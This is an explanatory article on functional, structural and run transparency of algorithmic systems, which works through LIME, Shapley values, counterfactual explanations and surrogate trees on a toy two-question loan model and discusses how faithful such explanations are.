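# Functional and structural transparency of algorithmic systems, and the accuracy of simplified explanations

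## Functional and structural transparency defined

An algorithmic system is any procedure, usually a computer program, that turns inputs into outputs by definite steps. Functional transparency is knowledge of the rule that leads from the inputs to the outputs, and structural transparency is knowledge of how the parts of the system carry out that rule. The distinction grew out of an argument about climate simulations in the philosophy of science, and it applies equally to software that diagnoses patients or scores loan applicants.

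Most such software contains a model. In climate science, a model is a set of equations, turned into code, that imitates the atmosphere and the oceans. Scientists write most of this code by hand. In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that takes facts about a case, called features (an applicant's income, say), and returns a prediction (the chance of repayment). *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) describes machine learning as the reverse of classical programming, because the computer derives the rules from data that people supply instead of applying rules that people wrote. In this process, called training, an automatic procedure makes small changes to the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The resulting model may predict very well and still look like a long list of numbers, even to the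 people who built it.

A system is opaque when skilled people with full access to it still cannot say what rule it follows, or how its parts produce that rule, or what happened when it ran. This is a different problem from a company hiding its code or a customer being unable to read code.

### Who wants transparency

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, keep about 100 of the 600 million collisions that their detectors register each second. Some considered letting neural networks do the sorting, which alarmed others because nobody would be able to reconstruct why a network had discarded a given collision. The philosopher Kathleen Creel starts from this case in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2019). Scientists want explanations, and they learn little new physics from a sorting program they cannot read. They also want to catch artifacts,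 which are results that the designers neither expected nor wanted. Scientists can often check a large computation only with more computation, so examining how it produced the result is one of the few checks available.

Developers want transparency so that they can debug their systems. Doctors often decline to use diagnostic software that gives no reasons, even when it has been shown to reduce error. People affected by an automated score want to know its basis, partly so that they can dispute it. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, lists eight such purposes and points out that the audience of an explanation is not always its beneficiary. For example, a shop may explain a recommendation only to get the customer to click through and buy. The explanation can be true, but the shop may have chosen it from many true ones because it sells.

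In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Paul Humphreys argued that where opacity is unavoidable, computational scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel thinks this is too hasty, because people who cannot have complete transparency may still be able to get the part their task needs, provided they can specify that part.

### Creel's three forms

Creel defines functional transparency as knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level, logical rules by which the program transforms an input into an output. A program can lack this transparency even when people wrote every line. Climate models, for example, grow over decades as scientists add sub-models of clouds, ice, ocean circulation and vegetation. These sub-models do not fit together by themselves, so programmers connect them with kludges, local fixes that have no theoretical motivation and exist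 only because the model breaks without them. The kludges may change the algorithm itself, so that any official description of the model no longer matches it.

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. It requires understanding how the code as written produces the result, which takes more than being able to read the code. Creel gives the example of a ready-made integration function in Python. The function accepts several kinds of data and always returns a number, but with some kinds it may not perform the calculation the programmer intended, and no error message appears. The programmer can check her own code line by line and find nothing wrong, because the problem is a mismatch between her expectations and code that somebody else wrote.

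Her larger example of such a silent error comes from the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies to study the accelerating expansion of the universe. Creel says that scientists implemented one model with two standard cosmology packages, CLASS (written in C) and CAMB (written in Fortran), compared the results, and discovered coding errors that the field had not known about. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (Krause, Eifler and colleagues, 2017) describes the comparison somewhat differently. In its account, the team compared two whole analysis pipelines, CosmoSIS and CosmoLike. CAMB is only one component of CosmoSIS, at least in the version that *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2021) describes, so the errors may not have been in CLASS or CAMB. Creel's point still holds, because the comparison exposed subtle coding errors that would probably have stayed hidden otherwise. Once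 the team had dealt with them, the remaining disagreement shifted the measure of fit (chi-squared) by no more than 0.045, which is negligible. The scientists knew their equations but not how the code carried them out, and they found the errors by comparing the outputs of two differently structured programs that implemented the same rule.

Run transparency is knowledge of a program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data. On telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons, for example, cosmic rays strike the electronics and flip bits, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. This corrupts the data even when the algorithm and code are correct, so engineers use special circuits that resist flips and detect and repair those that occur. Input data can cause similar problems. Courts in the United States use scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and some of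 these scores count prior arrests. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the data will be biased, and nobody will find that bias by studying the algorithm or code alone.

### A toy lender

An invented lender small enough to see whole makes the difference plainer. It asks two questions. J is 1 if the applicant has a stable job and 0 if not; P is 1 if the applicant has no missed payments and 0 otherwise. The rule is

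score = 20J + 10P + 40JP

and the lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. The last term counts only when both answers are yes, since otherwise the product JP is zero.

One programmer writes this as a formula, and the program multiplies and adds. Another programmer works out all the possible cases beforehand and stores them:

| Stable job (J) | No missed payments (P) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
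| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 70 | approve |

The second program does no arithmetic. It finds the right row and reads off the answer. The two programs implement the same rule with different structures, and no applicant could tell them apart because their scores agree in every possible case.

The structure matters to whoever maintains the program. If someone mistypes the 20 in the formula as 2, two scores change, from 20 to 2 and from 70 to 52, but no decision changes, so the error may go unnoticed for years. The same error in the table affects only one row. If the lender adds a third yes-or-no question, the formula needs perhaps one more term, while the table grows to eight rows. Now suppose a clerk enters J = 0 for an applicant who has a steady job and a clean record, so she scores 10 instead of 70. Neither program would show why, and somebody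 would have to look at the run to find out.

### Whether the forms come apart

Creel claims that the three forms of transparency are dissociable, meaning that a person can have any one of them without the others. She disagrees with two earlier accounts on this point.

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. In his 2004 book, he described transparency as the ability to break a process into modular steps, each acceptable both alone and in combination with the rest. On Creel's reading, he expected anyone who could do this to also get the explicit algorithm.

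She replies that breaking a program into steps is easy. A programmer can always trace the path that a program took, and most modern code is already divided into functions with one task each. Large programs are hard to understand because of their size and the way their parts interact. Checking a big enough program step by step would take longer than a human life and would produce a list of correct steps without showing how they work together. Speed is not the main obstacle, though some of Humphreys's wording suggests it is, since even the simplest sum on a computer runs too fast to watch and anyone can read the log afterwards. For example, someone who has all the weights of a small neural network that classifies images can calculate how each artificial neuron responds to a new picture, and so predict the label, but still may not know why the network gets the label right or how much any one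 neuron contributed.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds a further weakness in Humphreys's definition, which is that whether a simulation is opaque depends on which elements count as relevant. If they are large, such as the state of the simulated climate at a given date, there are few enough for a scientist to know them all, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are tiny, such as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is hard to see why anybody should need to. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is more opaque the harder people find it to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Treating opacity as a matter of degree seems right.

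Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) give the other account that Creel opposes, in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*. They define analytic understanding as scientists' ability to say how much each sub-model contributes to a climate model's successes and failures, and they think it is extremely difficult or even impossible to get. The sub-models interact while the model runs, so the output is not a sum of separate results. Kludges also tie the parts together, and later parts come to depend on earlier ones, so no one can cleanly remove the earlier ones.

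Creel answers that even if scientists could trace an algorithm's success to one component, they would not thereby understand the algorithm. Her example is Ray Fair's 1978 model of American elections, in which a strong economy returns the party in power to office. The model's success can be traced to the economic variable, yet political scientists remained dissatisfied because they did not know what process lay behind the correlation. This example supports her point less than it seems to, because the model's computation is not opaque and its critics wanted an account of voters. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, borrows a distinction between having no insight into how a model operates and having no insight into what it represents. The dissatisfaction with Fair's model is about what it represents, while Creel's three forms of transparency concern how a model operates.

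Modelling practice offers a better reply to Lenhard and Winsberg. In *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, O'Loughlin (2023) recounts how scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research found their model running too hot when they gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in varying configurations and traced the fault to the components that produce clouds. Lenhard and Winsberg could object that this does not settle how much of the error belongs to the clouds and how much to their interaction with everything else. But as O'Loughlin says, that objection could be raised against any diagnosis, and Lenhard and Winsberg concede that modellers tracked down some errors. It is reasonable to conclude that scientists do gain some structural knowledge of climate models, though it is partial and takes a lot of work to get.

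Creel's claim that functional and structural transparency are independent seems too strong. A person can know the rule without knowing the structure, as when someone learns the lender's rule but not whether a formula or a table produces the scores. Creel's own example is LIME, a method that lists the inputs that weighed most in one decision without opening the model. But if structural transparency means knowing how a program realises its algorithm, it is hard to see how a person could have it without knowing what the algorithm is. In Creel's counterexamples to Humphreys, the line-by-line trace and the fully listed network, people can see all the parts but do not understand what they jointly do, which falls short of structural transparency by her own standard. A person can therefore have access to all the parts, or understand some of them, without knowing the rule, but a full understanding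 of how the parts work together would bring that knowledge.

### Competing usages

The vocabulary is a mess, and a reader who moves between papers will meet the same words with opposite meanings.

For Creel, functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm. Many other writers care only about the relation between inputs and outputs, which can be the same for different algorithms. The lender's formula and table compute the same function, but a strict computer scientist might count them as two algorithms, since one calculates the result and the other looks it up. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, make the same distinction as the input-output writers. Their "statistical understanding" relates variations in a model's input to variations in its output, while their "component-level understanding" makes it possible to identify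 the part of the model responsible for a behaviour.

Walmsley uses "functional" in nearly the opposite sense to Creel. He defines functional transparency as transparency about a system's inner workings, and contrasts it with "outward" transparency, which is honesty about why a company built a system, what it can do, and whether the customer is talking to a machine. He then divides functional transparency into two kinds, a distinction that is useful whichever terms one adopts. A prisoner might ask why a program rated him an 80% risk, which calls for an explanation of one decision (a token, in philosophers' language), or how the program weighs schooling against family background, which calls for an explanation of the system in general (the type).

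A newer sense comes from insurance. In *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, Côté and Côté (2026) call a model functionally transparent if its prediction is a sum of functions of single inputs and functions of pairs of inputs, possibly with a fixed rescaling of the total. This definition concerns the model's form, not what anyone knows about it. The toy lender meets it, with 20J and 10P as the single effects and 40JP as the pair effect. The lender's model can also be written with no single effects and the whole four-row table as one function of the pair. Côté and Côté note that different structures can produce identical predictions, as these two do. They measure how much a model's component functions change when an insurer retrains it on new data, because such changes may not show in the predictions.

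"Structural" also varies in meaning. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) restates Creel's three forms, but notes that its own "structural" refers to who in an organisation can access which information, and that for the computational parts this is often closer to Creel's functional form.

Computer scientists more often start from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, who separates transparency from post-hoc explanation, which is produced for a finished model and may not show how the model works. He describes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a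 single solution. Many of Lipton's readers resist his conclusion that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Creel's objection to simulatability is that working through one path from input to output reveals little about the rest, since that path might be the one that ends immediately in an error message. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) credits Lipton, among others, for the term "algorithmic transparency" but applies it to the process from input to output rather than to the training procedure, as he did.

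Transparency can also mean disclosure. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) calls a language model transparent if its developer has published the architecture and weights. A model can meet that standard and still be wholly opaque in Creel's sense.

From here on, functional transparency means knowing the rule by which a system turns inputs into outputs, without reference to its parts, so the formula and the table count as one rule. Structural transparency means knowing how the parts together carry out that rule, and run transparency means knowing what happened in one execution. Simulatability means how well a person who has been given an explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs, which is a looser definition than Lipton's. In machine learning, "the rule" is the one the model has learned. Creel also includes the learning procedure in functional transparency, but the learned rule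 and the learning procedure raise separate problems. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the learning process remains opaque even with full access to it.

Creel defined "structure" for code, so the term has to be broadened slightly to cover trained systems. In a hand-written program, the code contains the rule. A neural network's code is mostly generic. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes them on, and the same few lines could serve a lender or a hospital. The weights make the network a lender. Take a perceptron, the simplest network, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. With a weight of 1 on J, a weight of 1 on P and a threshold of 1.5, it approves exactly the applicants whom the toy lender approves, though the numbers 20, 10 and 40 appear nowhere in it. A person can read this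 network's structure from its two weights. A large network has billions of weights, and a printout of them gives no more structural transparency than a list of every atom in a clock would. The parts worth knowing are the components that the weights form during training, such as the circuits that researchers look for inside neural networks. These have to be discovered because no programmer wrote them.

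## How explanations of behaviour are built without opening the model

Anyone who can submit cases to a model and read the scores can learn something about its rule by studying how the scores depend on the inputs, without finding the components inside it. This works equally well on the lender's formula, the lender's table or a network with billions of weights. Such explanations are post-hoc in Lipton's sense.

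Four methods of building these explanations are simple enough to work by hand on the toy lender. The example applicant has a stable job and a missed payment on her record, so J = 1 and P = 0, written (1, 0). She scores 20 but needs 50, so the lender refuses her.

### A simple model fitted near one case

A model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply close to one case, as a winding road looks straight over a few metres. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses this idea in a method called Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). LIME fits a surrogate model, a simple imitation that people read in place of the original. The surrogate only has to be accurate near the case being explained.

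The user first describes the case in terms a person can read. For a text, this is a list of the words in it, and for a photograph it is a set of patches that the software can show or grey out. The software then makes thousands of variations by removing words or patches at random, and runs the original model on each. Variations close to the original case get more weight:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

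Here x is the case, z is a variation, D is some measure of distance, and σ is a width that sets how quickly the weight falls away. The explanation is the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum measures how poorly g fits the original model f. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, such as the number of features in a linear model or the depth of a decision tree. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of features, so the output was a short list of words or patches with a weight for each. Explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 variations took under three seconds on a laptop.

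The list can reveal that a classifier relies on irrelevant words. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% right on posts it had not seen. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to this collection and would have failed on posts from elsewhere.

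For the refused applicant, the nearest variations are the two cases that differ from hers in one answer, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose the user gives these and her own case equal weight, and gives none to (0, 1), which differs from hers in both answers. The linear surrogate then has to match scores of 0, 20 and 70, and only one line does:

g = 20J + 50P

The linear surrogate is exact for those three cases. For (0, 1), an applicant with a clean record but no job, it gives 50, just enough for approval, while the lender's real score is 10. The surrogate's 50 is the 10 points for a clean record plus the 40 for having both a clean record and a job, and a linear surrogate cannot show that the 40 depend on the job.

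If the neighbourhood is widened so that all four cases count equally, the best-fitting line is −10 + 40J + 30P. Its scores are all off by 10, but all four decisions are correct. The job now has more weight than the payment record, so a user who allowed only one feature would get the payment record from the narrow fit and the job from the wide one.

So the width matters a great deal, and there is no theory for choosing it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) fitted straight lines to a curve around a single point and found that the line could slope up or down depending on the range. They compare the problem to a driver asking which way is north. Pointing is good enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road that starts out north may double back. The choice of readable description matters too, since it can rule out the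 true explanation from the start. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example that no list of image patches could explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

Creel uses LIME as her example of functional transparency without structural transparency, but only for a single decision, and she thinks it adds no run transparency either. When software diagnoses flu, LIME gives the doctor a list such as sneeze, headache and no fatigue, which shows roughly what counted. The list may also expose strange correlations, for instance if toe injuries help predict myopia. But the diagnostic system weighs hundreds or thousands of tiny factors and never builds a short linear model, so Creel calls LIME's output an "ersatz explanation" wrapped around the way the program really works.

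This seems right, except that she also describes LIME as providing the parts of the algorithm used in the particular decision, which overstates what it provides. The surrogate 20J + 50P is a different rule that agrees with the lender's rule, 20J + 10P + 40JP, near this applicant. The doctor or the applicant therefore learns something true about the lender's rule without getting any part of it.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

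LIME's weights describe how the score changes around a case. A Shapley value describes how much each input contributed to the score the case actually got. It comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how players who earn something together should share it. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time in random order, and credit each with the change that its arrival makes. The average over all possible orders is that player's share. In feature attribution the players are the inputs, and the thing they share is the score:

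φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the n inputs that leaves out input i. Here v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present, and the fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods for computing Shapley values to explain a model's output. They considered all explanations that consist of a base value plus one number per feature, a class that includes LIME's, and showed that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The base value and the feature numbers must add up to the model's output. A feature that is absent must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its number must not fall. LIME's usual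 settings, which Lundberg and Lee call heuristic, can violate the first and third conditions.

Computing the values exactly requires scoring every group of inputs, and the number of groups doubles with each added input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs. Software therefore samples groups and estimates the values with a weighted regression much like LIME's, except that the theorem fixes the weights.

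The theorem does not fix what it means for an input to be absent. The lender's program cannot run with the job question left blank, so something has to go in the blank. One option is to fill it from a baseline, a comparison case that the user picks. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this Baseline Shapley:

v(S) = f(the applicant's values for the inputs in S, the baseline's values for the rest)

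If the baseline is (0, 0), someone with no stable job and a missed payment, the starting score is 0. Switching the job answer to the applicant's raises the score to 20. Switching the payment answer changes nothing, because she also missed a payment. The job therefore gets +20 and the payment record 0, regardless of the order of the switches.

The baseline person (1, 1) scores 70. Their job answer is already the same, so the job gets 0. Switching their payment answer drops the score to 20, so the payment record gets −50.

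The order matters only for the baseline (0, 1), which scores 10. Changing the job first raises the score by 60, and then changing the payment record lowers it by 50. Changing the payment record first lowers the score by 10, and then changing the job raises it by 20. Averaging the two orders gives the job +40 and the payment record −30.

A user can also compare the applicant with a group. Suppose that of the lender's last 100 applicants, 40 had both a stable job and a clean record, 40 had neither, 10 had only the job and 10 had only the clean record. The average score of all 100 is 31.

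| Comparison | Starting score | Stable job | Payment record | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | +20 | 0 | 20 |
| Baseline (0, 1) | 10 | +40 | −30 | 20 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 70 | 0 | −50 | 20 |
| 100 past applicants, marginal | 31 | +12 | −23 | 20 |
| 100 past applicants, conditional | 31 | +22.5 | −33.5 | 20 |

The marginal version uses each past applicant in turn as the baseline and averages the results. For "job present, record absent", the conditional version instead takes the average score of all past applicants with stable jobs, which is 60. That average is high mostly because four in five of them also have clean records, so the job gets credit for the clean records that tend to come with it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional version, but *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the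 most commonly used software computes the marginal version.

Both versions have drawbacks. Sundararajan and Najmi show that conditional values can give credit to an input the model doesn't use if it is correlated with one the model does use. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten variables, and the conditional method still assigned non-zero values to the other seven. Such a value could easily mislead someone checking whether a model uses race. The marginal method avoids this problem, but it combines one person's answers with another's, so it may score people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The training data included no one like that, so the model's output for such a case may mean little.

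Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that having so many versions makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That is a little strong, since the result settles how to divide the score once the user has defined absence. But it does not help the user define absence, and there is often no natural choice. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that data in tables rarely contains a neutral reference case. Even a row of zeros may not be neutral, because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates with a model that uses height and weight. An average person is a more reasonable baseline there, but anyone of average height and weight will then get zero for both features, however much the model depends on them. More computing power does not help, because changing the background data changes the quantity that the software is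 estimating, according to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026).

### The smallest change that reverses the decision

The applicant may not care how her 20 points break down. She wants to know what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the output, with everything else held constant. Wachter and colleagues proposed it for people affected by automated decisions because it requires no understanding of the model's logic. They find the change by searching for a new case x′ that makes the following as small as possible:

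λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the person wants and d is the distance from her actual case. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. Different random starting points can end at different solutions, which the user may present as alternatives. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a measure of how widely feature k varies in the data. Dividing by it puts dollars and years on a common scale. Adding up plain differences instead of squared ones tends to leave most features alone, and that keeps the explanation short.

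The user's main choice is the distance measure, and Wachter and colleagues show how much it affects the explanation. They trained a small network to predict first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then looked for changes that would bring students to an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Using squared differences without scaling produced a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible, and an exam score of 20.6. Scaling by the standard deviation gave 2.9 and 34.1. With the median absolute deviation, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

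For black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the model depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways the decision could have gone differently.

Finding a counterfactual for the toy lender takes no search, because only two cases differ from the applicant's in one answer. Only one of them, (1, 1), leads to approval, so she would have got the loan if she had missed no payments. Anybody can check this by entering the changed case. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses a language model to explain other models and relies on this kind of check. The software accepts a counterfactual only if the explained model's decision changes, and it treats SHAP values as noisy evidence that needs checking.

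A correct counterfactual can still leave out something the applicant needs to know. Hers does not mention her job, although a clean record adds 50 points with a stable job and only 10 without one. If she leaves her job for better-paid temporary work to keep up with her payments, she may reapply as (0, 1) and score 10, lower than before.

### A small tree for the whole model

A manager or a regulator may want to know what the lender does in general. A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates the complex one across all cases. The calculation resembles LIME's with every case weighted equally. A common choice of surrogate is a small decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions ending in a prediction. The user picks the tree T that minimises

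Σ (f(z) − T(z))², among trees of depth d or less

over some collection of cases z. The tree learns from the model's outputs and never sees whether borrowers repaid, so it is a description of the lender and not of the borrowers.

A tree with two questions reproduces the toy lender's decisions exactly by predicting refusal first for anyone without a stable job and then for anyone with a missed payment. If only one question is allowed, the tree depends on the data. For the 100 past applicants, the best question is about the job. Those without a stable job score 2 on average and those with one score 60, so the tree predicts approval for everyone with a stable job. This matches the lender's decision for 90 of the 100 people. The other 10 are those who, like the refused applicant, have a stable job and a missed payment, so the tree wrongly predicts that she will get the loan.

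If all four cases were equally common, the averages would be 5 and 45, and the same one-question tree would predict refusal for everyone. The user must therefore choose the tree's depth, the collection of cases, and whether to count errors in scores or in decisions. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature can be important overall but unimportant in a particular case. Having a job separates the lender's customers better than the payment record does, but this applicant already has a job.

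### Why true explanations conflict

The lender can give the applicant two accurate but very different explanations of her score, depending on whom it compares her with. A feature she shares with that person cannot account for any difference between their scores. If the other person also has a missed payment, the lender might tell her that her job added 20 points and her payment record had no effect. She would probably conclude that there is nothing wrong with her record. If the other person also has a stable job, the lender might tell her that her payment record lowered her score by 50 points and her job made no difference, which makes the record look like the entire problem.

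This would happen even if the lender just added 20J + 10P, but the reader could then convert one answer into the other, because a clean record would be worth 10 points to everyone. With the extra 40JP, the value of a clean record depends on J, so any explanation that gives one number per input has to pick a context or average over several. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit against the baseline (0, 0), but the second gets all of it against (1, 0). They call both answers valid relative to their baselines, and want anyone who publishes attributions to report the baseline and other assumptions used.

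Explanations also differ in purpose. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that American lenders give to people they turn down. Official guidance suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of other applicants. A counterfactual identifies the smallest change that would have led to approval. A lender giving principal reasons might cite an applicant's bankruptcy, while one giving a counterfactual might cite the same applicant's slightly low income, although both use the same model. Principal reasons are closer to a justification of the decision, and counterfactuals are closer to advice. Advice about the easiest thing to change may hide that the decision depended mostly on something the person cannot change.

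This gives the lender a lot of freedom. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant needs to know about it so she can dispute it. A lender that would rather not reopen its files could use the baseline (0, 0) and tell her, without saying anything false, that her payment record had no effect on the score.

### Which changes count as possible

Counterfactuals appeal to many people because they are meant to offer recourse, meaning steps a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. Barocas and colleagues object that whether they do so depends on unstated assumptions.

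One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a model looks at income and time in the current job, and a rejected applicant learns that $5,000 more a year would have been enough. If he moves to a better-paid job, his time in the job goes back to zero and he may be rejected again. If he waits for a raise, both numbers go up, and a raise of less than $5,000 may be enough. Neither option changes income alone. The applicant to the toy lender has even fewer options, since she can only wait for her missed payment to drop off her record.

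The distance measure also involves an assumption about how changes in different features compare. One lender's data may make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, while a competitor's data makes it $10,000, so the two may recommend different things to the same applicant. Neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for him. A lender also doesn't know about the rest of his life. Advice to stay in his job would be bad if he were about to leave it for one with better health insurance.

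Barocas and colleagues also question whether the model will stay the same. Lenders retrain their models, so by the time an applicant has made the suggested change, it may no longer be enough. He can also overshoot, because some models favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. Lenders also set interest rates, so a lender could base the counterfactual on whichever rate earns it the most, and the applicant might never learn that he could have qualified for a cheaper loan.

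Wachter and colleagues anticipated some of this. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, and suggest that a lender could promise by contract to honor them for a certain period. They also note that counterfactuals have uses other than recourse. A person who learns that the decision depended on her payment record can check whether the record is correct, even if she can't change it. This is a good argument for using counterfactuals to contest decisions, but it doesn't show that they work as advice.

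A more technical reply is to build feasibility into the method. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) rates each feature by whether changes that the person could actually make to it would reverse the decision. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, 92.7% of LIME's explanations and 77.3% of SHAP's contained no feature that the person could change to reverse the decision. Adjusting SHAP to account for which changes are possible helped only a little, raising the share with at least one such feature from 22.7% to 29.7% for one model. Explanations built from the responsiveness scores contained only such features, as expected, because the scores select for them. Someone still has to specify which changes are possible and for whom.

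The applicant knows best which changes would suit her, so other researchers propose asking her or giving her a tool to try out changes herself. Barocas and colleagues consider these perhaps the most promising remedies but doubt that lenders will adopt them. With enough trials, someone could reconstruct the model, and the toy lender's model takes only four. If the lender instead tries to work out what would suit her, it needs to know about her health, her family and her plans, so she gets better advice but loses privacy.

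In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk takes the objection further for government decisions. Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual lets a person achieve more, and that being able to reverse a bad decision helps people plan their lives. But whoever selects the counterfactual gains power over the person who has to act on it. Child protection agencies already use software that estimates the risk to a child at home. Pamuk imagines such a system telling parents what they must do to keep their child, such as stop drinking or move house. They could hardly refuse, and would have no way to ask why that change mattered. A longer list of options would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the agency would still write the list.

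Barocas and colleagues suggest legally requiring decision makers to act in the interest of the people they advise, as lawyers must for their clients. They also call for research into what people do with these explanations. At a minimum, they want decision makers to disclose how they generate the explanations. For its Shapley values, the toy lender would need to add only one sentence to the letter, naming the person it compared the applicant with.

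## How accurate explanations of behaviour are

The usual measure of an explanation's accuracy is fidelity, the share of cases in which the explanation implies the same output as the model. For a model f, an explanation g and N cases,

fidelity = (1/N) × Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they differ. If the outputs are scores instead of decisions, researchers replace the match with some measure of how far apart they are.

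The linear surrogate 20J + 50P correctly predicts the toy lender's decision for three of the four types of applicant. The exception is (0, 1), someone with a clean record but no stable job, whom the surrogate would approve but the lender refuses. If 5% of applicants are of this type, the surrogate has 95% fidelity even though it is wrong about every applicant of this type.

Fidelity measures how closely an explanation matches the model, regardless of whether the model is accurate. If half the people the lender refuses would have repaid, the lender's model is poor at judging borrowers, but a surrogate that copies all of its decisions still has perfect fidelity. Simulatability also depends on the reader, so a decision tree with a thousand branches could have perfect fidelity and be useless to anyone trying to predict the model's decisions.

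An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it describes the steps the program actually takes. The two-question tree from the last section matches every decision the lender makes, so its fidelity is 100%. But it is not mechanistically faithful, because neither the formula nor the stored table works by checking the job first and then the payment record.

Writers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" inconsistently. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, uses "fidelity" for the match between an explanation and the model's internal mechanisms. Researchers who study text classifiers usually call this "faithfulness", but their standard tests use only the model's outputs. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes two of these tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency.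 Comprehensiveness tests whether an explanation has found all the words that matter, by masking the ones it ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction changes. Sufficiency tests whether the highest-ranked words alone are enough to reproduce the prediction. However, a classifier's prediction on a sentence with many words missing may mean little, because it never saw such sentences in training.

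How convincing an explanation is has little to do with how accurate it is. A heatmap centred on a tumour looks right to a radiologist even if the software relied on something else in the image. Lago and colleagues call this quality plausibility and score it separately. In their tests on synthetic mammograms, heatmaps changed noticeably when the radiation dose fell or the image was rotated, although the detector's accuracy stayed stable.

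### What an average hides

Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are students. Many students have no missed payments because they have hardly borrowed, and no stable job because they are studying. As a result, 40 of the students are of type (0, 1), compared with only 10 of the other 800 applicants. The surrogate's fidelity is still 95% overall, but it is 80% for students and almost 99% for everyone else.

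Two explanations with equal fidelity can also be wrong about different people. Among the 100 past applicants in the last section, the linear surrogate is wrong about the 10 who have only a clean record, and the one-question tree is wrong about the 10 who have only a job, so both score 90%. An applicant with a job and a missed payment would be much better off with the linear surrogate, but she couldn't tell that from the scores.

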